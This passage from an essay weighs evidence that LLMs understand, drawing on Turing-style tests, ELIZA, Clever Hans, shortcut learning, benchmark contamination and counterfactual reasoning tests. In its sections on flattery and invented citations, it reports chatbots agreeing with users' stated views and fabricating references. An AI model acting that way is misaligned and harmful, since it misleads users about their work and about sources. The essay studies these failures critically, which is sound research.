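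Thirty-six people completed the game. Each typed questions that went to another participant and to ChatGPT, saw the two answers side by side, chose the human and gave a reason. There was no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Instead of writing a persona, the researchers showed the model the instructions that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. In their final judgements, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total:

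$$\frac{17-16}{36}\approx 0.03$$

Guessing would produce a score of 0 and a perfect score is 1, so the prediction failed. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own part, so Bergen's suspicion that models can't work out how to seem human also looks weaker, at least for this newer model.

The result is less firm than it sounds. Passing required only that the judges' score not differ significantly from chance, which is easy to meet with few judges. With 36 judges, their long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. The games were also long but involved little questioning. Judges asked about five questions on average, and nobody asked more than 13.

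The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 questions by what the judge relied on and scored each group the same way.

| What the judge relied on | Share of questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
| Signs of a self, such as memories, tastes and emotions | 41% | 0.14 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of LLMs | 14% | 0.29 |
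| Contact with the physical world | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did clearly worse than chance. Half of them started with language, and colloquial Finnish misled them most because they took it as a sign of a human author. One judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves, then decided based on a missing comma and a casual verb form. This is good evidence for the causal claim in the charge against people who believe LLMs understand, that surface cues lead people to see a person whether or not there is one. It does not bear on the deficit claim, because both witnesses gave sensible advice.

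Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of LLMs worked best, but there were only 24 of them, and their advantage fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Judges who asked about memories and feelings were right somewhat more than half the time but, oddly, ended up less confident than the other judges.

People who share a demanding activity may be better judges. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the LLM was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. It may have lacked some understanding of climbing, or it may only have been bad at acting the part, like the Finnish Somalis who understood Finland well and still got caught.

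Segersven and Henttonen argue that the old complaint about surface mimicry underrates how much competence fluent interaction takes. This is fair, and ELIZA's scores support it. But a judge has to vary the questions deliberately to learn *which* competence a system has. *Understanding Is a Process* recommends replacing a single verdict with a series of tests that probe successes and failures along different dimensions of understanding. The user with the brother and the car was doing this on a small scale when she asked first for a fact she had mentioned and then for what would follow if the facts were different.

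### Questions that make no sense

Another way to probe is to ask a question that has no sensible answer and see whether the system notices. In June 2022, a year before he changed his mind about such systems, Hofstadter published in *The Economist* a set of these questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it replied that they typically eat toast and fruit. It also gave a world record for walking across the English Channel and a date on which the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" because it didn't realize that it had no idea what it was saying.

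These were good probes. GPT-3's answers were fluent, on topic and in the right form, as they would be if it matched the form of a question without checking whether the question made sense. In a new conversation, DOCTOR would have replied to the question about the eggs with WHY DO YOU ASK. That is a better answer, but DOCTOR would have given the same reply to "What did he sell?"

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, replied in 2023 that an LLM may be a mirror that reflects the intelligence of its interviewer. He called this a reverse Turing test, because we would then learn more about the person than about the machine from the conversation. A model trained to continue text has learned that silly questions are usually followed by silly answers, so a question about what fried eggs eat may get a joke in reply.

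If a model gives foolish answers because it mirrors foolish questions, then a brilliant conversation may likewise owe its brilliance to the user, and Dawkins's delight at Claude would be evidence mostly about Dawkins. Models do mirror at least the user's tone. In the experiment that compared GPT-3 with ELIZA, suspicious users and GPT-3 both became more negative as they went on.

Someone could easily test whether an LLM also reflects a user's knowledge by asking it the questions about norvane, the made-up liquid, first in the words of a careful physicist and then in the words of a person who plainly thinks that all frozen things float. An LLM that only mirrors its users should do much worse the second time. And when a user doesn't know whether frozen norvane floats, a correct answer with a correct reason can't be a reflection of her knowledge.

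Hofstadter's results no longer describe current models, which usually respond that fried eggs don't eat and that the Golden Gate Bridge has never been to Egypt. This is an improvement, but his questions have been in print since 2022, so good answers to them no longer prove much. A new set would be a better test, and it should include odd questions that do have answers. "Has anyone ever walked from France to England?" sounds like one of Hofstadter's, but people have walked through the Channel Tunnel. A system that had only learned to reject strange questions would get it wrong.

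Cappelen and Dever would deny that GPT-3's blunders showed much. They call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind, and point out that small children often say bizarre things and make up answers. They are right that one absurd answer doesn't prove that a system has no mind. But they also hold that correct answers are evidence of knowledge, so wrong answers must count at least a little against it. Their own case against ELIZA rests on its poor performance in a back-and-forth exchange.

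The type of mistake matters more. A child who says that eggs eat toast will probably giggle, and will change her story if asked where an egg's mouth is. A follow-up question like this can distinguish a joke or a lapse from an answer given without understanding.

### When conversations get long

Cappelen and Dever's contrast is about how long an impression lasts, and Freire and colleagues object that LLMs can become less accurate as a conversation goes on. The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues. They split the instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a word problem into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per message. The 15 models they tested scored 39% lower on average than when they received the full instructions at once.

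When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the drop came from getting the information gradually. The models tended to propose a solution too early and then build on it even when later messages contradicted it. The drop was mostly in reliability. The same model could do well in one run of a conversation and badly in the next, while the scores from its best runs fell much less.

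Unlike ELIZA, which keeps almost nothing of the conversation, these models held too firmly to their own first attempt. A sceptic can reasonably say that a system which understood the task would notice that the new message had changed it. A defender can answer that people also anchor on first guesses. Settling this would require giving people the same instructions in the same pieces. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone citing the 39% against a current model should rerun the test first.

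The decline damages one use of Cappelen and Dever's argument. A model building on a wrong guess writes just as fluently as before, so a user who isn't checking will go on feeling understood while the answers get worse. She therefore can't treat that lasting impression as evidence that the system is still following her.

Freire and colleagues also object that better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. This is a real danger when the system is used for conversation for its own sake. A system that improves at small talk, slang and sympathy will convince more people that it understands, whether or not it does. The objection is weaker when users can check the improved answers. If a system goes from failing the questions about norvane to getting them right, its users will probably be more impressed, but they will also have more reason to be.

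### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that would pass any conversational test of limited length and understand nothing. Its makers write down in advance a sensible reply to everything the judge might type at each point in every possible conversation of that length. When the judge types, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. All the intelligence in the replies comes from the people who wrote them, much as DOCTOR's shrewd response to the word "always" came from Weizenbaum.

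If such a machine is possible even in principle, then passing the test is not the same thing as understanding. Asking more questions doesn't change this, because the makers can always add more pages.

Nobody could build it, though. Suppose that a judge's question has ten words and that each word could be any of eight, which gives about a billion possible questions, or $10^9$. The makers need a separate reply for every sequence of questions, so after $k$ questions the list has about

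$$N = (10^9)^k$$

entries. Two questions already require $10^{18}$ replies. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so it would have to store more than two million replies in each of them. Five questions, the average in the Finnish test, require $10^{45}$. Nine require $10^{81}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at around $10^{80}$.

Block knew that Blockhead was impractical, but he was attacking a definition, and even an imaginary exception is enough to refute a definition. Someone who treats conversation as evidence of understanding can accept his argument and still treat it that way. Cappelen and Dever, who take this position, compare it with finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones could conceivably be innocent, but that bare possibility doesn't weaken the evidence against him. To weaken the evidence from conversation,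 they say, a sceptic has to name the feature that Blockhead lacks, argue that understanding requires it, and show that LLMs lack it too.

The size of the table rules out the possibility that LLaMa answers a judge's third question by looking up a stored reply to that conversation. It must be working the reply out from something far more compact. That could be a grasp of what the judge is talking about, or a large collection of shortcuts, each covering a great many similar conversations. Shortcuts are not a far-fetched possibility. They would be most useful in the kind of conversation that most judges chose to have, in which thousands of people have already described a similar day in similar words.

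## Clever Hans and ELIZA as two kinds of mistake

A questioner can also unknowingly give away the answers to her own test. In Berlin in 1904, crowds watched a horse, Hans, answer questions in arithmetic, spelling and music, mostly by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for four years with wooden pins and a counting frame. Fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten never charged admission and Hans also answered strangers correctly when his owner was away. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for the signals that animal trainers use and found none.

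### How Pfungst tested the horse

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that solved the puzzle. Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, tested Hans both on questions whose answers the questioner knew and on questions that nobody present could answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Then they repeated the test, knowing the total themselves.

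| Test | Right when the questioner did not know the answer | Right when the questioner knew it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, and Pfungst used blinkers to find out how. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when large blinkers blocked his view. The smaller blinkers von Osten had provided let Hans peer round the edge. In 39 of 108 tests with these, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted such cases as tests in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, which made it look as though Hans could answer without seeing anyone.

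Hans's accuracy also depended on how far away the questioner stood. He responded accurately at distances up to three and a half metres, but got only a third of the answers right between four and four and a half metres, and none right beyond that. Von Osten asked most of these questions himself, believing that Pfungst was testing the horse's hearing.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst then gave the cues deliberately. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. If Pfungst raised his head slightly late, Hans drew back a foot that was already on its way down, as if he had caught a mistake at the last moment.

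The questioners did not know they were doing this. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn stood beside him and thought of numbers. All but two made the same head movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed.

### Where each mistake lies

Pfungst concluded that all the higher mental processes in the horse's performance were "those of the questioner". Something similar is true of ELIZA, except that Hans's questioner did the thinking before the reply, by working out the sum, while ELIZA's user does it afterwards, when she works out what IN WHAT WAY might mean. Hans's reply could also be correct without generous interpretation, as fourteen taps would be for six plus eight.

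| | ELIZA | Clever Hans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the error lies | In finding content in a reply that has little | In assuming that a right answer came from the ability being tested |
| Are the answers correct? | Most are neither right nor wrong | Nearly all, if the questioner knows the answer |
| What exposes it | Reading the script, or asking a question that needs a particular answer | Hiding the answer from the questioner, or the questioner from the horse |
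| What remains afterwards | A few shrewd rules, which Weizenbaum wrote | An exceptional eye for small movements |

Neither remedy works on the other mistake. A blind test would reveal nothing about DOCTOR, because it would print the same reply whether or not the person typing knew the answer to her question. Longer conversations would not have exposed Hans, because the questioner unknowingly cued the answer to each new question. Harder questions would not have helped much either. Pfungst remarks that Hans would have had no trouble if von Osten had asked him for the logarithm of 1,000.

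When Hans seemed to know about logarithms, a careful questioner might have wondered how he had learned about them, though a believer would have taken it as a triumph. Schillings, a zoologist, came to have such doubts. Hans had convinced him, and he brought new guests to see the horse every day. He changed his mind because of tests in which nobody knew the answer, and he was also struck that Hans could answer questions that should have been impossible for him. Questioning can therefore raise suspicion when success comes too easily, but confirming that suspicion takes a blind test.

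Explaining the trick helped Hans's audience less than it helps ELIZA's. Carl Stumpf, who directed the investigation, writes in the introduction to Pfungst's book that spectators learned from Schillings which movements to look for, came back, and declared that there was nothing in the explanation. They couldn't see the signal, whereas someone who has read DOCTOR's script can predict its next reply. Researchers still forget to guard against such cues. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains of animal studies in which the same person sets up the choice, presents it, watches the animal and records the result.

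### The tag in the corner

Machine-learning researchers use Hans's name for systems that get right answers from the wrong features. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two programs that label photographs, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. Both scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. The researchers then calculated how much each part of individual photographs contributed to the label. In one photograph of a horse and rider, the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the bottom left corner, which contained a tag giving the picture's source.

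About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the link between the tag and horses. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The tag can't explain all of the classifier's success, since most horse photographs didn't have one. For some of those, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and for others on hurdles and similar scenery. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software added to make pictures square, and the researchers missed this when they inspected its results by hand. One system can therefore use good evidence for some answers and an irrelevant cue for others.

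The name *Clever Hans* now covers both a cue from the questioner, as with the horse, and a cue in the test material, as with the classifier. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the machine-learning sense as equivalent to a "shortcut". Pfungst's method would not have worked on the classifier, because the classifier would label a tagged Ferrari a horse no matter who showed it the picture. To expose the cue, someone had to alter the picture itself.

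### From the horse to the chatbot

TechTalks' *A dog, a horse, and a GPT large language model* (2023) applies both kinds of story to LLMs. In a joke, a dog answers a bartender's questions about grooming, construction and baseball with barks that sound like "rough", "roof" and "Ruth". The dog resembles ELIZA because the listener turns the barks into words. A fourth question would probably expose the dog, whereas Hans would have answered it correctly too.

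Most writers who compare LLMs with Hans are warning against trusting successes too quickly. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses him to illustrate the risk of crediting AI systems with too much, but also aims not to credit them with too little. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) ask whether LLMs that seem able to reason about other people's minds really can.

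*Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a claim that is closer to the original story: people who carefully word their requests to an LLM may be drawing out the right answer without meaning to. This could happen even with a model that knows nothing. Suppose that it picks at random from four options, and that a user who knows the right one rewords her question after each wrong reply, up to five attempts in all. Her chance of getting the right answer is

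$$1-0.75^5\approx 0.76$$

When a user stops at a model's right answer, her decision to stop selects that answer, just as the questioner's jerk of the head made Clever Hans stop tapping at the right number. If she didn't know the answer, she would have no reason to stop there.

### Flattery

Flattery by chatbots, which researchers call sycophancy, fits the Hans model well. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) observes that it typically appears only after the user has stated her opinion or feelings. Hans would presumably have confirmed a questioner's mistake too, tapping 15 for someone who believed that six plus eight was 15.

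The remedy for Hans also works here. A novelist can say that a stranger wrote her chapter, or ask about it once as its proud author and once as someone who dislikes it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found that ChatGPT changed its judgement when they framed a question differently. Others tested it on their own writing, or on proposals they knew were flawed. These users knew the right answer, as Hans's questioners did, but they could hide it because they were typing.

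Flattery is hard to see without a deliberate comparison. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that when people worked on problems with two chatbots, one more flattering than the other, the vast majority couldn't tell the chatbots apart.

Confronting the chatbot doesn't help much. *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) points out that a chatbot accused of something problematic is likely to acknowledge it and apologise, because that is what usually follows an accusation in the training text. The confession may then be another reply shaped by what the user has revealed. The user could check by accusing the chatbot of flattery after it has written a plainly critical review. If it apologises for that too, its apologies aren't evidence that it did anything wrong.

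Knowing about the problem may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who suspects that the chatbot may be flattering her and correctly allows for this when she revises her beliefs. She can still become more and more confident of something false. An extremely flattering chatbot is less of a danger to her, since she soon notices the flattery and discounts what it tells her. The result comes from a mathematical model of idealised users, so it doesn't establish how often awareness fails to protect real ones.

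The Hans model explains how the praise comes about but not why people enjoy it. A user who takes "a stunning piece" as a sign that someone admired her essay is also making the ELIZA mistake. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word "sycophancy" because, it argues, a sycophant seeks some advantage and an LLM has no interests. It calls the models complacent instead. Whether LLMs have interests is in dispute, but the comparison with Hans doesn't depend on it, since Hans's interest in carrots didn't show whether he could add.

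### Invented citations

Suppose an LLM supports a claim by citing an article that doesn't exist, with plausible surnames, a real journal and page numbers. Hans is a poor model for this case because the answer is wrong, and a user who knew the literature might well have received the same reference.

ELIZA is a better comparison, since the reader supplies something that isn't there. People who give a reference have normally looked the article up, so the reader assumes that somebody did. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes a broader error of this sort, which it calls *epistemia*: readers accept plausible wording as a substitute for truth.

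The comparison with ELIZA is still imperfect. Unlike DOCTOR's reply IN WHAT WAY, a reference makes a claim that a user can refute in a minute with a library catalogue. She can't pick out the one false reference among ten just by knowing how LLMs work in general, so she has to look them all up. Her findings will also settle less than they would with DOCTOR. An invented article is good evidence that the LLM didn't consult a source, but the claim it was meant to support may be true, and the LLM may have explained it well.

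### Familiar exam questions

Correct answers to well-known exam questions look most like Hans's, because everyone agrees they are right and the only dispute is over how the model reached them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses both the horse and the photographs to make the point that a correct output doesn't reveal how the system produced it.

Unlike Hans, an LLM would give the same correct answers to an examiner who didn't know them. Any unsuspected source of its answers is in the wording of the questions or in the training data, so the photographs are a closer parallel than the horse. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) shows that simple features of benchmark questions can predict the answers. A model could therefore use these features as a shortcut, but this doesn't establish that a given model does. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural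 network learned from the same tagged photographs as the other program but made little use of the tag. Researchers can find out whether an LLM uses a shortcut by altering the questions, as they altered the photographs.

"Clever Hans" is a slightly odd name for a model that has simply memorised the exam. Hans remembered hardly any answers, and on Pfungst's evidence he couldn't repeat a number he had just heard. Such a model is more like a student who has seen the exam in advance.

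### Reading people as a skill

Hans couldn't add, but Pfungst judged that he could perceive movement far better than the average person. Stumpf had at first doubted that a horse could see what a circus manager had missed.

Later studies suggest that horses in general are good at reading human cues. Proops, Rayner and colleagues (2013) report in *The Responses of Young Domestic Horses to Human-Given Cues* that adult horses use subtle signs to tell whether a person is attending to them. Horses under three could use the direction of someone's body but not the movement of the head or whether the eyes were open, so the finer skill seems to develop with age or experience. Hans's questioners gave useful cues only when they knew the answer, and *Horses with sustained attention follow the pointing of a human* found that attentive horses make a similar distinction, following the pointing of someone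 who knew where food was and ignoring someone who didn't.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that, to a cognitive scientist, Hans's reading of posture is far more impressive than arithmetic would have been. The Skeptic's *The impressive thing about AI isn’t whether it thinks* similarly argues that we should be impressed by how well chatbots judge the way we think. If that is right, a novelist who feels understood by a chatbot could be right that it picked up something about her, even if she is wrong that it grasped her book.

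The evidence from flattery supports only a modest version of this. Agreeing with an opinion the user has just stated takes far less skill than spotting a millimetre's movement that a questioner doesn't know she has made. A fairer test would be to give an LLM several paragraphs a person wrote on a neutral subject, ask it to predict her views on something she didn't mention, and compare its predictions with those of human readers. Success would be evidence of skill at reading people, but would provide little evidence about whether the LLM could follow a novel.

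*Towards a Clever Hans Test* applies the horse's story to beliefs about sentience. People may unknowingly prompt a chatbot to behave in ways that make it seem more sentient to them. Dawkins's conversations with Claude are an obvious candidate, since he proposed the name Claudia himself. Someone could test this by repeating the conversations without supplying a name, a friendship or an interest in consciousness, and seeing how much of the Claudia persona still appeared.

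### When neither model fits

*Noosemia* (2025) coins its title word for users' attribution of intentions to generative AI. It presents this as a descendant of the ELIZA effect with "fundamental differences", because users project different things onto systems that can express so much more. Stone and Stojnić likewise note that ChatGPT is not a simple system as ELIZA was. These differences are reasons not to rely too heavily on the comparison with ELIZA, but giving the attribution a new name does not show whether it is correct.

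ELIZA and Hans are also both examples of mistakes, so neither can describe an LLM that answers correctly because it has the ability in question. If a user doesn't know whether frozen norvane floats, she can't give the answer away, and the reply "it sinks, because a litre of it weighs more" has a definite meaning that she doesn't have to supply. The LLM might still produce that answer without any grasp of floating, because something in the question closely resembles its training text.

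That suspicion is reasonable, but Pfungst tested his. His blind tests first showed that Hans's success depended on the questioner, though no one yet knew how. Pfungst then found the movement that cued Hans and used it to make him tap any number he chose. A critic of LLMs who has done neither, and says only that there must be a cue somewhere, could make the same claim about a horse that really could add.

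## Controlled tests for answers reached the wrong way

A critic who suspects that an LLM relies on a hidden cue can test for it, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. The critic changes whatever a shortcut would depend on, keeps the ability that the questions require the same, and measures how far the score falls. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorized a worksheet does this when she gives him the same kind of sums with different numbers. If he can add, he does about as well as before.

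*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two changes of this kind. Some models had answered maths problems correctly without writing out any reasoning, so they might have worked out the answers silently or remembered them. If a small edit alters a problem's meaning, such as changing "twice" to "three times", a model that reasons should change its answer, but one that relies on memory may repeat the old one. Rewording the problem without altering its meaning should not affect a model that reasons, but a model that had recognised the original wording may now answer wrongly.

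### What contamination does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train LLMs on so much text from the web that a popular test can be included by accident.

Suppose that a test has 100 questions, that 30 of them were in the training data, and that the model remembers the answers to all 30. Suppose also that it can solve 60% of new questions of this kind. It gets 30 right from memory and about 42 of the other 70 by solving them, so it scores 72 instead of 60. In general, if $c$ is the share of questions it remembers and $a$ is the share of new questions it can solve, then

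$$\text{score}=c+(1-c)\,a,\qquad \text{inflation}=c\,(1-a)$$

For a model that can solve 95% of new questions, the same leak adds only 1.5 points, so a small drop on new questions doesn't show that the training data were clean. But the leak matters much less for such a model, because it can solve nearly all the questions anyway. Judging what a model can do therefore requires its score on the altered questions, not only the size of the drop.

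Recall can be a legitimate way to reach an answer. A person who knows what a haiku is, for example, has to remember it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as retrieving a text almost word for word, typically in a way that survives only small changes in wording, and warns against treating every correct recall as memorization.

### Addition in base 9

A model may also have learned a procedure that works only under the usual conditions, and testing it with new numbers would not reveal this. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore changed the rules of familiar tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, the right-hand column adds up to eleven, which is one nine with two left over, so the answer is 82. Someone who understands carrying needs to change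 only the number at which they carry.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 attempted 11 tasks in their usual and altered forms. One altered task used a version of the programming language Python that counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and another used chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues also checked whether each model had taken in the new rule, for instance by asking which number follows a given one in base 9. (After 18 comes 20.)

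The models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 had to write programs that drew objects upside down, the share that were valid code fell from 99% to 62%. GPT-4 usually passed the checks on the new rules, so it didn't fail simply because it had ignored them.

Familiarity explains part of the pattern. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 9 and base 10 but didn't close it. Most scores on the altered tasks were better than chance, though, and models that did well on a usual task tended to do well on its altered form. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

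They also admit that they couldn't always keep the difficulty the same. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 uses an extra digit symbol. These differences could explain a small drop in accuracy, but hardly a fall to nearly zero.

### Oliver's kiwis

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made problems that contain an irrelevant remark. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

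| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With a useless remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to most of these models. Still, 21 of the 25 models tested scored better on the original problems than on the typical new version. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a hint of contamination, but it's a weak one. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original 100 problems are themselves only a sample, and a model that can solve 87% of such problems will often score three points higher or lower on 100 of them by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant on those assumptions.

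The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. The kiwi problem is arguably unfair, because school problems rarely include irrelevant information and a pupil might guess that small kiwis don't count. That objection is weaker for another problem, which lists the current prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant remark. Llama3-8B's accuracy did not improve and Phi-3's fell slightly, so an assumption that every remark had to be used probably doesn't explain their errors.

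Adding the useless remarks lowered the score of the strongest model in the table by about 15 points, compared with 63 for Phi-3-mini. Later tests show the same pattern. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates new versions of these problems with the same calculations and answers, notes that most researchers had tested older or smaller models, where the effects are large, and that the few leading models tested showed smaller declines.

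*MemoReason* (September 2026) tested nine models on questions about documents in which invented names and details had replaced real ones. For example, a text about a real scientist might become one about a fictitious scientist with different dates. This changes her age when she won a prize, but perhaps not whether she won it before she married. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but only three did significantly worse on those whose answers had stayed the same. We'd expect this if the models had been relying partly on memory, since a remembered answer is wrong only when the answer has changed. On arithmetic questions, six models did significantly worse, with drops of 4.7% to 7.2%. The models evidently read the new documents, but what they already knew about the real ones still made some difference.

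### Right definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that asking for a definition of a concept is a reasonable test of understanding for people but not for LLMs. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to produce a rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked, it recognised that its words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a *potemkin*, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

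Their argument depends on how people go wrong. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define the haiku wrongly, and will also write every haiku wrongly in the same way. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to catch him. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct verdict on whether $x$ is a valid use of the concept, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ contain all the ways in which people interpret the concept. A set $S$ is a keystone if

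$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

An LLM has potemkin understanding of a concept if its interpretation agrees with the correct one, $f^*$, on everything in $S$ but differs from it somewhere outside $S$. Exams written for people would then be poor tests of that LLM, because their questions were chosen to catch human misunderstandings.

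Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They got 94.2% of the definitions right. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples of it, produce new ones and edit others. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these later answers that were wrong. For classification, the researchers doubled that share so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing, which gets half of yes-or-no questions right.

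The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. Because of the doubling, 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples and got about 73% right. They were still much worse at classifying than at defining, and a user who judged them by their definitions alone would have overestimated them. But the name overstates the result, because a façade with nothing behind it would not get 73% right.

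Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent. A model produced either an example of a concept or a non-example, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, about 1.5%. In another test, models answered a benchmark question, wrote and answered related questions, and graded their own answers, including some they had deliberately made slightly wrong. The potemkin rate, which is double the share of wrong grades, was 0.62, so about 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve of its own mistakes.

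A weakness of this last measure is that it counts any slip by the grader as a failure to understand the concept. In one case Claude wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. That is correct, but Claude then disagreed with it. A person who works out a family tree correctly and gets it wrong on a second attempt has been careless, and we wouldn't usually say he doesn't know what a cousin is.

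The two tests of self-agreement also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most in the simpler test but were among the best three in the grading test. o3-mini was nearly perfect in the simpler test but below average in the grading test. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

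Another objection is that defining a concept is too easy to serve as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a student who can state the quadratic formula might not convince us that he understands it until he has used it a few times. When they also required a model to make some correct classifications to pass the keystone, its later results improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model that gets each question right 90% of the time would do that only $0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$ of the time.

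### Disks and river crossings

Another way to test whether a model is using a general method or repeating familiar answers is to make the same puzzle larger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with *large reasoning models*, which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules stay the same as disks are added, but $n$ disks need at least $2^n-1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

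Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost perfectly with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They did no better when the question included the solution method and they only had to carry it out.

In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there too. The models mostly failed with three or more pairs, though the three-pair version takes only 11 moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same puzzle, and by its formula three pairs and a boat have only $2^7=128$ possible arrangements, many of them forbidden. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had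 seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

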